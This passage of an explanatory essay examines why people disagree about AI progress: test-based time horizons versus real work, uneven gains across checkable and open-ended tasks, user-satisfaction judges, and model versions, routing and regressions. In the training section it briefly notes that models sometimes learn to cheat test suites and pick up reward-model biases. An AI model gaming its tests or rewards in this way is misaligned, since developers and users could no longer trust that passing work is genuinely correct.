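The technology writer Ramez Naam bases his argument on the 80% level. He calculates that test-based estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's real-work horizon and 41 times as long as Google's, which he takes from data Google released with its Gemini 4 Argon model. He adds that OpenAI's real-work horizon at this level grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

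To get such a ratio, Naam needs two task lengths: the length at which a company's agents succeed 80% of the time in its own records, and the length at which METR's tests would show the same success rate. METR doesn't have the second figure for every model. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR has limited capacity and may skip releases. Naam therefore estimates the figure from the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which has tended to rise along with METR's horizons.

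He also estimates from tests that the best model available on September 1 had a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply a real-work horizon of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The comparison below assumes that the ratios of 33 and 41 were calculated from the same figures.

| At 80% success | OpenAI | Google |
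|---|---|---|
| Horizon in the company's own work | about 12 minutes | about 9 minutes |
| Test-based estimate for comparable models | about 6.6 hours | about 6.2 hours |
| Ratio | 33 | 41 |

OpenAI's figure of 12 minutes is plausible because it is close to the 16 minutes that its October percentages imply. The objections are mostly about what the ratio means.

#### The conversion from ECI

Critics have told Naam that ECI might not be the right starting point. When the index began, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. A ratio of 33 is about five doublings, or 25 points. The ECI scores would have to be about 25 points too high to explain the whole gap, which is more than the 20-point difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Errors that large are very unlikely.

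The relation between ECI and time horizons might not hold for the newest models, for which METR has few tasks long enough. METR's November result offers a partial check. If "about a working week" means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and if the 80% horizon is shorter by the same factor as it was for GPT-5 (about 5.5), then the 80% horizon is a little over 7 hours. That is 36 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, close to Naam's ratio of 33. The estimate of 26.7 hours looks high by comparison, so the ratios of 133 and 177 derived from it are less reliable.

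The ratios have no fixed meaning, and a better conversion wouldn't change that. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that nobody has a scale of AI capability on which one more unit always represents the same improvement, as one more degree does for temperature. A horizon 33 times as long therefore doesn't mean 33 times as much ability. Fithian found, for example, that longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI in a range that includes both 12 minutes and 9 minutes. If the same holds for OpenAI's tasks, going from 12 minutes to 30 would take very little extra ability, and the part of the gap that matters is from 30 minutes to 6.6 hours, a factor of 13.

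#### Changes in what staff delegate

If researchers gave agents harder tasks in October than in June, the agents could have improved a great deal while their success rate barely moved. This objection is strong against Naam's claim about slow growth, since OpenAI says it can't separate changes in the agents from changes in task difficulty. It is weaker against the gap itself, because task difficulty would explain the gap only if researchers were choosing tasks far harder than METR's tasks of the same length. In that case, METR's tasks would be a poor guide to what researchers want done, which is Naam's point.

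The two sources may also measure human time differently. METR timed people on tasks that were new to them. If OpenAI's classifier estimates the time for a researcher who already knows the code, it will assign fewer hours to the same job, making OpenAI's horizon shorter even if the agent is equally capable. Nobody outside OpenAI can check how large this effect is.

#### Impossible tasks

Some tasks that people give to agents are impossible, at least without help. The request may leave out something essential, the agent may lack access to a file, or the idea may not work. Test designers try to avoid such tasks. When METR (2025) tried agents on real jobs from public software projects, it prepared a working environment for each job and checked that the agent had enough information to finish.

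A small share of impossible tasks can greatly shorten a model's 80% horizon. METR measured GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%. If 15% of tasks at every length became impossible, GPT-5 would have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall. On the same curve of success rate against task length, it could do that only for tasks shorter than 5 minutes. Its 80% horizon would shrink by a factor of 5.5 with no change in the model. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon.

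This is probably the best objection to Naam's numbers, and it may also explain why OpenAI's 80% horizon seems to have hardly moved. It matters much less at the 50% level, where the same 15% of impossible tasks would shorten GPT-5's horizon only from 137 minutes to about 88. A comparison at 50% is therefore fairer to the tests. METR's working week is about 18 times as long as the 2 hours 13 minutes that OpenAI's October figures imply, and correcting for 15% impossible tasks would lower the ratio to about 12. A gap between tests and work remains, but the ratio is well below 33.

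A comparison of what models can do should leave out impossible tasks, but someone deciding how much work to hand over to a model should count them against it. Real work includes impossible tasks, and a good employee would notice them and ask.

#### Differences between companies

Perhaps Anthropic is far ahead of the companies whose records Naam used. He has little Anthropic data, since Anthropic has not published comparable records.

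A late-2026 comment by the LessWrong user nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers some support for the idea that companies differ. It separates the ECI trend by company. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. Anthropic has since caught up and is now improving faster than OpenAI. OpenAI's figures may therefore be a poor guide to the pace at Anthropic.

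They can't explain the gap, though. Naam's ratio of 33 compares OpenAI's records with test-based estimates for comparable models, so it doesn't depend on Anthropic's position. The two companies' best models also score within a few points of each other on the public index. Defending the tests would require Anthropic's agents to do far better in real work than OpenAI's despite similar test scores, which would itself show that test scores are a poor guide to real work.

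Naam is therefore right that a model's time horizon on METR's tasks greatly overstates the length of ordinary work that people can leave to it. His exact multiples are much less certain, and the slow growth he describes may be due as much to the tasks as to the agents.

### More code, but few more releases

Even when agents succeed at the tasks people give them, their organization may not produce much more. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in a 2026 study of programmers that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, while software releases rose by only 30%.

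Skeptics can take this as a sign that the extra code isn't worth much. Agents can produce code faster than anyone needs it, and some of it only repairs what other agents broke. But the gap could appear even if the models were good. Suppose that writing code is 36% of the work behind a release, and the rest is deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and approving it. If programmers write code 2.8 times as fast and everything else takes as long as before, a release takes 77% of the original time, and the team can put out 30% more releases. Even if writing the code took no time, the team could put out only 56% more.

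OpenAI expects the same effect in its own research. As agents take over some tasks, the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time, and those tasks and the supply of computing power will limit the pace. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) make a similar argument about science in general. They studied over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages, and after about a third of their requests, scientists followed up to clarify, check or revise the model's output. If experiments or peer review limit a field's progress, faster reading and writing will do little to speed it up.

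Both explanations predict a lot of activity and few releases, so the 180% and 30% figures can't show by themselves which is right. It would help to know what happens to the extra code. If most of it comes back for repairs, the models are at fault, and if it sits waiting for review, the organization is short of reviewers.

Even then, the distinction isn't clear. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and models did worst at that kind of work in METR's November tests. A better model could remove some bottlenecks by making these judgments as well as carrying out the work. Other bottlenecks, such as a customer wanting only one new version a year, would remain however good models became.

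## The view that progress is uneven and both sides report correctly

People who hold the third view think that models have improved enormously at some kinds of work and modestly at others, and that much of the dispute arises because each person generalizes from the kind they know. A mathematician who has watched models prove old conjectures and an office manager who has noticed little change since last year can both be describing AI accurately.

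Karpathy's post of April 2026 is the best-known statement of this view. It partly concerned people who judge AI by old or free products, but Karpathy thought that even someone who paid $200 a month for the best models would see much less improvement in search, writing and advice than in programming, mathematics and research. Wallstreetcn's *刚刚，Karpathy警告：全人类对AI的认知正在彻底撕裂* recounts his two reasons. Companies can train a model most effectively where a computer can check the results, and they put most of their effort into the work that earns them the most money.

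In October Karpathy added that the size of a person's problems matters too. People who only ask questions that a paragraph can answer will never find out what a model can do, because that takes large, hard problems they want solved. He guessed that about 20 million people use the best models for technical work, while one to two billion occasionally use free products. According to InternetUA's *Лише п’ять тисяч людей у світі знають справжню силу ШІ* (2026), he thinks managers and others who mostly deal with people may understand where AI is heading without feeling any effect on their own jobs.

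### Why training favors work that a computer can check

Language models first learn to predict text. Developers then improve them by reinforcement learning, and for programming one round of it goes roughly like this:

1. The developer gives the model a programming problem, along with tests that a correct program must pass.
2. The model writes several programs, say 16.
3. A computer runs the tests on all of them. Suppose that 4 pass.
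4. The training software adjusts the model's numbers so that the choices made in the 4 successful programs become slightly more likely, and those made in the other 12 slightly less likely.
5. The model moves on to another problem.

Nobody has to read the programs, so a company can repeat this an enormous number of times. The method needs problems of the right difficulty. If all 16 programs fail, or all 16 pass, there is nothing to compare, so the model learns nothing. Programming and mathematics offer a huge supply of problems at every level of difficulty. In a later talk, which Dubach summarizes, Karpathy added that verifiable fields also attract more training environments, the simulated workplaces in which models practice.

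Training a model to write a letter to an angry customer is much harder. The model can write 16 letters as easily as 16 programs, but no test will pick out the best four. People could read them all, but people are slow and expensive, and they disagree. Developers therefore often train a second model to predict which answers people will like, and use its predictions as the reward. Any mistake in those predictions becomes part of the training. If the second model scores long answers too highly, the first will learn to write long answers, whether or not readers want them.

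*UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 26 models could predict whether ordinary answers had pleased the user. It used 2,000 answers from a popular Chinese AI assistant, half of which had pleased the user and half of which had not, judging by feedback such as the "like" and "dislike" buttons. The most accurate model, Claude Opus 4.7, was right 75% of the time. It recognized 89% of the good answers but only about 62% of the bad ones, so 30% of the answers it approved had displeased the user. DeepSeek V3 caught only 12% of the bad ones, and all 26 models leaned toward approval. A company that used one of these models to judge answers when training another would often reward bad ones.

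A judge that Hong and colleagues trained on about 17,000 examples of real feedback did better. It caught 72% of the bad answers, but its overall accuracy was still only 77%. Tests for computer programs also have flaws, and models sometimes learn to cheat them, but a good test suite makes far fewer mistakes than this judge.

A reliable way to check any kind of work would remove much of the difference in progress. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI was rumored to have a "universal verifier" that would do this. Nothing concrete had come of the rumors when Karpathy wrote his post the following April, according to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*.

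Karpathy's two reasons are hard to separate in programming, which is both easy to check and lucrative. Mathematics separates them better, because few customers pay for proofs but computers can check them. Progress there has been perhaps the most spectacular of all. Businesses pay a great deal for advice, which is hard to check, and Karpathy lists it among the slower areas. These cases suggest that ease of checking matters more than revenue, though AI companies also get good publicity from famous proofs.

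### The same release for two people

How much of this progress reaches a person depends on their task mix. For any number of tasks, the formula is:

perceived gain = sum of [weight × (new success rate − old success rate)]

The weights add up to 1. In the following invented example, a new model is much better at coding and slightly better at search and writing.

| Task | Old model | New model | Gain in points | Programmer's weight | Editor's weight |
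|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 30% | 70% | 40 | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Search | 80% | 84% | 4 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Writing | 75% | 77% | 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The programmer gains 0.8 × 40 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 32.6 points. The editor gains 0.05 × 40 + 0.45 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 4.8 points. The programmer's gain is almost seven times as large.

The programmer is more impressed, partly because their success rate started so low, but the editor still has the more dependable tool. With the same weighting, the programmer's overall success rate rises from 39.5% to 72.1%, and the editor's from 75% to 79.8%.

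This is a ceiling effect. Someone whose tasks already went well 75% of the time can gain at most 25 points, and someone at 96% can gain at most 4. We can allow for the ceiling by comparing the share of old failures that disappeared, which is 54% for the programmer and 19% for the editor. The ceiling explains some of the difference between them, but the model also improved less at the editor's kind of work.

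A small gain in an already high success rate can matter a great deal to someone who gives a model long jobs. Suppose a model's success rate on simple requests rises from 96% to 99%. Someone who chats with it gets one bad answer in a hundred instead of four, and may not notice. But if an agent has to complete 20 such steps in a row without a mistake, and the steps succeed or fail independently, it will finish 44% of its jobs at the old rate and 82% at the new one.

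Willison (2026) describes something similar in *2026 in LLMs (so far)*. He considers Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, both released in November 2025, to be incremental improvements on earlier models. But he says that with them, coding agents crossed "an invisible line" from often making mistakes to being reliable enough for daily use. There was no such threshold for people who used the same models for conversation.

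The formula also treats a person's weights as fixed, but a better model can change them. Suppose the editor hears how good the new model is at coding and starts having it write small programs, so that the weights become 0.25 for coding, 0.35 for search and 0.4 for writing. The gain is then 12.2 points, compared with 4.8 under the old weights. An editor who never tries coding will keep reporting the smaller gain. Measured inflation similarly depends on whether economists price the goods people used to buy or the goods they buy now.

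### Different users, the same answers

People often disagree about what counts as a success, even when they give a model the same task, though the example so far has assumed that they agree. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) studied how people test models informally, which many users call "vibe-testing". It surveyed 51 volunteers recruited through social media, 82% of whom had tested models this way, most often by trying tasks from their own work or comparing two models' answers side by side. Almost all of them (92%) judged answers by whether they were correct, but 59% also looked at clarity and 41% at how well an answer fitted their way of working. And 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested.

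These percentages describe enthusiasts. All but about three of the 51 volunteers were AI specialists or other technical people, and 92% used AI every day. We can't infer from the survey whether ordinary users feel the same mismatch, but it shows that the feeling is common among people who know the benchmarks well.

Itzhak and colleagues then tested whether different kinds of users would prefer different models. They took 100 problems from each of two programming benchmarks and invented four users: a beginner, an intermediate learner, an AI researcher and an advanced developer. Each had preferences about what to ask for and what to value in an answer. Two models answered each problem in its original wording, in a neutral rewording, and in versions rewritten to suit the user. If only one model's answer passed the benchmark's tests, that model won. Otherwise the judges compared the answers on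 qualities such as clarity and tone, weighted by what the user cared about.

One comparison was between GPT-5.1 and the older GPT-4o. For one of the benchmarks, the table gives the share of problems on which GPT-5.1 won.

| Invented user | Original wording | Neutral rewording | Rewritten for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 9% | 8% | 94% |
| Intermediate learner | 16% | 19% | 77% |
| AI researcher | 63% | 70% | 97% |
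| Advanced developer | 88% | 95% | 82% |

With the original wording, the newer model won 9% of the time for the beginner and 88% for the advanced developer, even though they had the same problems and the same two models and differed only in what they valued. When the question was worded to suit the beginner, the newer model won easily. In another comparison, GPT-5.1 lost to a much smaller OpenAI model in the same way because, as Itzhak and colleagues noticed, it tended to answer bare questions with a short solution, while the small model explained itself at length like a tutor. A beginner who asks bare questions could therefore honestly report that the stronger model is worse, and might change their mind after learning to ask for an explanation.

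However, the judges in this experiment were language models, including GPT-5.1, which judged its own answers. Six graduate students checked a sample of 32 comparisons by choosing the answer that the invented user would prefer. They agreed with the models 89% of the time on the original wording but less often on the eight comparisons with rewritten questions, and Itzhak and colleagues call that part of the check inconclusive. The check therefore gives some human support for the effect of different values but hardly any for the reversal for beginners when the question changes, and no actual beginners took part.

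### Progress in ordinary conversation

Most people use AI assistants for casual questions and conversation, but researchers have measured progress there much less than in programming. Hong and colleagues looked for progress by testing 26 models on 4,900 conversations in which the assistant's answer had displeased the user. Each model wrote a new answer, and a judge they had trained on user feedback decided whether it was good. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave a good answer 57% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7, which Hong and colleagues regard as a leading model for coding, did so 44.5% of the time, behind DeepSeek V4 Pro at 49.7%.

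Newer models usually scored higher than older ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 6.3 points, and Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.5 by 6.6. But OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 30.8%, lower than both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, before GPT-5.5 reached 41.2%. For 16 of the models, Hong and colleagues calculated a rank correlation between release date and score, where 1 means every later model beat every earlier one and 0 means release date and score were unrelated. They got 0.52 and describe the trend as positive but weak. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.85, so the true correlation could be close to zero or quite strong.

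A rank correlation also measures how regularly scores rise, not how much. This one combines models from several companies with different styles, so a company that started far behind could improve steadily and still weaken the overall trend. The gains of about 6 points within a family are easier to interpret. They are real but modest, and the ceiling effect can't explain why they aren't larger, because the test deliberately includes only requests that an assistant had handled badly, and even the best model failed on 43% of them.

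These results fit Karpathy's argument, with some reservations. The conversations were in Chinese, and Chinese models had an advantage on questions that needed local knowledge. The researchers, most of whom work for the technology company Tencent, also relied on an automatic judge that is wrong about 23% of the time. In a blind check, five people preferred the answers the judge had called good in 83% of cases, but the check covered only 30 pairs, chosen because the judge's ratings of the two answers clearly differed. Still, this judge is probably better than an ordinary model. A Gemini model approved 93% of DeepSeek R1's answers, while the trained judge approved 39.5% of them.

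### One ability or many

A single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, predicts many of a model's benchmark scores, which may seem inconsistent with such uneven progress. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines this with principal component analysis, a standard method for finding patterns in a large table of numbers, in this case one with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The method finds the weighted sum of the columns that accounts for as much of the variation among models as possible. It then finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

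The first component explained about half the variance. All its weights were positive, and the largest were of similar size, so we could call it general capability. Epoch AI then compared the remaining components with those from random tables of the same shape. Only the second was large enough to suggest a real pattern, and it was a borderline case. Its weights were positive for tests in which an agent operates a computer or does office work, and negative for tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that ranked highest on it were all from Anthropic, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

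The large first component is compatible with uneven progress. Three successive models might score 30%, 50% and 70% at coding and 75%, 76% and 77% at writing. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, so a single component would account for all the variation, even though the gain in coding is 20 times the gain in writing. Principal component analysis detects whether abilities rise together, while Karpathy's claim is about how much each of them rises.

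Epoch AI's method may make models look more alike than they are. Most models have no scores on most tests, so Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the scores of the five most similar models. It included only models with at least eight real scores, which limits the problem.

#### The deep and contingent readings

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large shared component. In the "deep" reading, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks with little in common, so a developer who raises it gets a model that is better at everything. In the "contingent" reading, models have many separate abilities, and each needs its own work. Scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things, and companies have the money to work on all the abilities at once.

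Progress in AI has sometimes been narrow and sometimes broad. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict text from the web, but they outperformed specialized programs at many language tasks.

The difference matters a lot to the editor in the invented example. In a deep world, progress in coding would eventually improve search and writing too. In a contingent one, the editor would have to wait until a company decided that search and writing were worth the expense. According to Epoch AI, progress could still be broad in that world, but only for as long as growth and investment let developers pay for every part of it.

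Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent reading. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' spending on specialized training data may be stronger evidence, since they would need such data less if skills carried over easily. But they may buy the data for one purpose and find that it helps with others.

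Later results have not settled the matter. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* found that most generations of Claude scored higher in software engineering than their general index would suggest, and lower in mathematics. The gap in mathematics may have been closing, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general score. These scores compare Claude with other models, so a low score does not mean that Claude was bad at mathematics. Since then, internal Claude models have produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Perhaps mathematics improved because the models' general ability did, or perhaps Anthropic worked on mathematics specifically. Only the company knows how much training went into each subject.

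A better test would use a task that developers have not prepared for. Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark and checking whether scores on it rise with general capability. If they do, that supports the deep reading. The contingent reading gains support if models that lead on everything else do no better on this benchmark than weaker ones. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model. People also pay more attention to benchmarks on which the best models fail, which would bias any collection of unusual tests toward the contingent reading.

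AI companies could test more directly how far skills carry over from one field to another. They could take two copies of a model, train one further in mathematics alone, and compare the two at writing, design and customer service. An outsider with access to both copies could check the result.

### Is the gap growing?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan make a stronger claim than Karpathy's. In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues wrote of a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and its performance on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they worry that most attempts to measure whether AI can automate AI research use tasks whose success is easy to verify, and so miss the open-ended tasks, where progress is slower.

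Their own evaluation project, CRUX, gives agents long, messy tasks instead. In its first results, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers that agents wrote after attempting open-ended AI research. This is good evidence of a gap, because models that can prove famous conjectures could not produce an acceptable paper from open-ended research.

It is weaker evidence that the gap is growing. Showing growth would take at least two measurements of open-ended work at different times, and a rejection is little evidence of whether this year's papers were better than last year's would have been. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the evaluations regularly with better models and harnesses. This would show how the best available systems progress, but not how much of the progress comes from the models rather than the harnesses.

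The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index fit poorly with Karpathy's argument. People have to judge the work because computers can't, yet the best agent's success rate has risen steeply. One possible explanation is that these tasks are hard to check mechanically but not open-ended. The client has decided what to make and supplied a brief, whereas a researcher has to decide which question is worth asking. If this is right, a clear goal may matter more than a mechanical check, and people who do commissioned design work should expect larger gains than Karpathy's argument implies.

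### Which tasks should count

The third view explains much of the dispute, but some disagreement remains when the tasks are the same. Naam's argument is about software and AI research, the fields where Karpathy sees the most progress, and Naam still finds a wide gap between test results and daily work. Two programmers with the same tools and similar jobs can also disagree about a new model. And people can be wrong about how much AI helps with their own tasks, like the developers who overestimated how much time it had saved them. Both sides could be right because their mix of tasks differs, but confirming this requires measuring the success rates.

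Supporters of this view could also use it to explain away every result. If a model disappoints someone, they can reply that that person tried it on the wrong tasks. The view is testable only if its supporters say in advance which tasks will improve most. Karpathy's version meets this condition to some extent, since people can usually tell beforehand whether a computer could check a piece of work.

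The main objection is that unevenness explains why people see gains of different sizes, but not which tasks should count in measuring how much AI has improved overall. Suppose the 20 million technical users in Karpathy's estimate all had the programmer's weights from the invented example, and 1.5 billion occasional users had the editor's. The average gain is about 5 points if every user counts equally, but 32.6 if every dollar counts equally and only the technical users pay. Both figures come from the same success rates, so we could not choose between them by testing the model further.

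How to weight different tasks depends on what the answer is for. A company deciding whether to buy a model should weight tasks as its own staff would. A government that wants to know whether AI has made cyberattacks easier should give nearly all the weight to hacking, although very few people use AI for it, because a handful of them could do a lot of damage. Accurate reports from a billion chatbot users, whether satisfied or bored, would be almost irrelevant to that government.

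## Which version and setup each person tested

Two people with identical jobs can still disagree about a product because they are using different models under one name. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, these were some of the models that people could reach through ChatGPT in November 2026:

| Plan and mode | Model |
|---|---|
| Free or Go (a low-cost plan), Chat | GPT-5.6 Luna |
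| Plus, Chat | GPT-6 Sol, at up to High effort |
| Pro, Chat at the top setting | GPT-6 Pro, which runs on GPT-6 Astra |
| $200 Pro plan, after the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro | GPT-5.6 Thinking, at Medium effort |
| Work or Codex, for users who select it | GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol |

Chat is the ordinary conversation window, while Work is a mode for longer office tasks. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it did not change which models were available in Chat. A subscriber who read about the release and tried a few questions in Chat was therefore judging an older model.

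People on ChatGPT's free plan may not be able to find out which model they are using. According to the October 7 entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), they will get GPT-6 Luna, but the help page, which OpenAI updated later, still lists GPT-5.6 Luna.

Even a model's full name can be ambiguous. In August 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-5.6 Sol to give shorter, more focused answers and make fewer factual errors. According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), the new version was only for Chat, and Work and Codex kept the old one. After that, a programmer using Codex and someone planning a holiday in Chat could both report on "GPT-5.6 Sol" but have used different versions.

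### Effort, routing and voice

Most leading models now have an effort setting, which controls how long they reason before answering. On the Plus and Pro plans, ChatGPT's Instant setting doesn't move to a higher level for hard questions, and OpenAI warns that typing "think harder" won't change the level. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 Instant could switch to the Thinking version automatically. Someone who relied on that would now get quick answers to hard questions until they raised the setting themselves. OpenAI also switched Plus and Go subscribers from GPT-5.5 to a mini version after 160 messages in three hours, until the limit reset.

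Automatic switching between models caused much of the confusion when GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, explains that the name covered several models, some weaker and cheaper than others. A program called a router picked a model based on each request, but many users thought GPT-5 was a single model. The router broke for part of the launch period, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the next day that "GPT-5 seemed way dumber". Willison (2025) reproduces his post, and Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) also quotes it.

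People who tried a difficult question during those hours may have got an answer from one of the weaker models. But the fault doesn't explain all the disappointment. Several days later William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, told Goldman that each earlier GPT had been a massive jump and that GPT-5 was "not noticeably better" than GPT-4.

Voice users waited longer for a current model. OpenAI kept the old voice model, which answered simple questions badly in April, until July 2026 and then replaced it with GPT-Live. Willison (2026), in *Introducing GPT‑Live*, calls the new model very impressive and notes that it can hand harder questions to GPT-5.5. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-Live at high effort scored 84% on GPQA's science questions, compared with 45% for its predecessor. Voice users still don't all get the same help, because OpenAI paired the mini version with GPT-5.5 Instant and the high-effort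 version with GPT-5.5 Thinking. An opinion of ChatGPT's voice mode formed in June may have been accurate then, but it is now outdated.

### The 2023 study of GPT-4

Companies also revise models without telling anyone. In 2023, GPT-4's critics cited *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared OpenAI's March and June snapshots from that year. Chen and colleagues first asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* mentions headlines about whether ChatGPT was getting dumber.

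All 500 numbers were prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering yes, or zero by always answering no, without being able to tell primes from other numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed this out in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tested the same models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that both versions were equally bad at the task and that only their usual guess had changed.

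In a revised version of the study, Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers of their own. GPT-4 then scored 84.0% in March and 51.1% in June, about what guessing would give. The two teams had chosen their composite numbers differently. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, so that the last digit couldn't give the answer away. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about two-thirds of composite numbers end in an even digit or a 5. Someone who called those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84% on the revised test. The drop looks like a real loss of ability, though in March GPT-4 may have done no more than spot these easy cases.

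The June version had stopped showing its work. Chen and colleagues told both versions to think step by step, but the average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June. Their other mathematical task asked how many "happy numbers" lie in a short interval (a number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1). Accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, and a change from guessing yes to guessing no can't explain this drop, because the answer is a count. The instruction to think step by step had added 56.6 points in March but only 3.2 in June. Without it, the two versions scored about 27% and 32%. The June version was therefore no worse at answering directly, but it no longer wrote out the steps that had produced most of the March version's correct answers.

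A change in a model's behavior can harm users as much as a loss of ability. Chen and colleagues also found that the June version more often added text around its code, and they counted such answers as failures without checking whether the code itself was right. Someone reading the answer in a chat window would hardly mind the extra text, but a program that tried to run the whole answer would stop working. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this kind of change makes it hard to build reliable products. In *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced*, Willison doubted that GPT-4 had declined, but suggested that the lack of release notes might matter more.

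### Products that did get worse

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse, and this time Anthropic confirmed it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three bugs. A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers, including 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on August 31. A misconfiguration corrupted some text from Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for periods of four to nine days. A compiler bug interfered for almost two weeks with how Haiku 3.5 picks its next word from the most likely candidates. Anthropic denied in *Model output quality* (2025) that it ever deliberately weakens its models to cope with demand.

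How much of this a person noticed depended on the model, the day and the access route. The routing error affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests through Google Cloud's Vertex AI, so a company that bought Claude there could truthfully report no change. Anthropic's own tests also missed the decline. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and that privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

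A second decline, in the spring of 2026, came from the harness. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes weeks of complaints about Claude Code to three changes:

| Dates in 2026 | Change to Claude Code | Models |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 to April 7 | Default effort went from high to medium | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| March 26 to April 10 | After an hour's idleness, a bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
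| April 16 to April 20 | New instructions limited most final answers to 100 words | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

None of the three changes affected people who used the same models through Anthropic's API, the connection that other companies' software uses. Within Claude Code, a developer who took a lunch break on April 8 could come back to a forgetful agent, while a colleague who had worked without a break saw nothing wrong. Opus 4.7 came out on April 16, and anyone who tried it in Claude Code during its first four days did so with the word limit in place. Anthropic had tested the limit for several weeks before releasing it and seen no decline, but later found that it caused a 3% drop on one evaluation.

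InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff had been using different builds of Claude Code than customers had. Some users were better placed to see the problem. Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the agent had become more likely to start editing code before studying it. InfoQ considers the symptoms a close match for the causes Anthropic found, though the company has not confirmed every claim in the analysis.

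These cases show that complaints can reveal a fault before a company's own tests do. But people also complain about models that have not changed, so a wave of complaints is a reason to investigate, not proof that a model has become worse. Official wording can also be misread. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports an incident on November 27 in which the model returned more errors than usual. Users would have seen failed requests, which are not evidence about the quality of the model's answers.

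### Scores from versions that the public didn't get

Sometimes the published score belongs to a model that customers can't use. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a second-place rating of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, a ranking in which people vote between two anonymous answers. But Meta had entered an "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation. The version it offered for download later ranked about 32nd, so people who used that one had good reason to wonder how Maverick had placed so high. The Arena's operators said that Meta should have made the customization clearer, and they revised their rules.

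In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely difficult mathematics. When OpenAI released the model in April 2025, Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, tested it and got about 10%. OpenAI had let the December model use far more computing power on each problem, and it said it had optimized the released model for speed and everyday use. OpenAI also tested o3 on 180 problems, while Epoch used a different set of 290, and OpenAI may have had a better harness. The higher score may well have accurately reflected what o3 could do at great expense, but it was a poor guide to what a subscriber would get.

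### How testers set up the same benchmark

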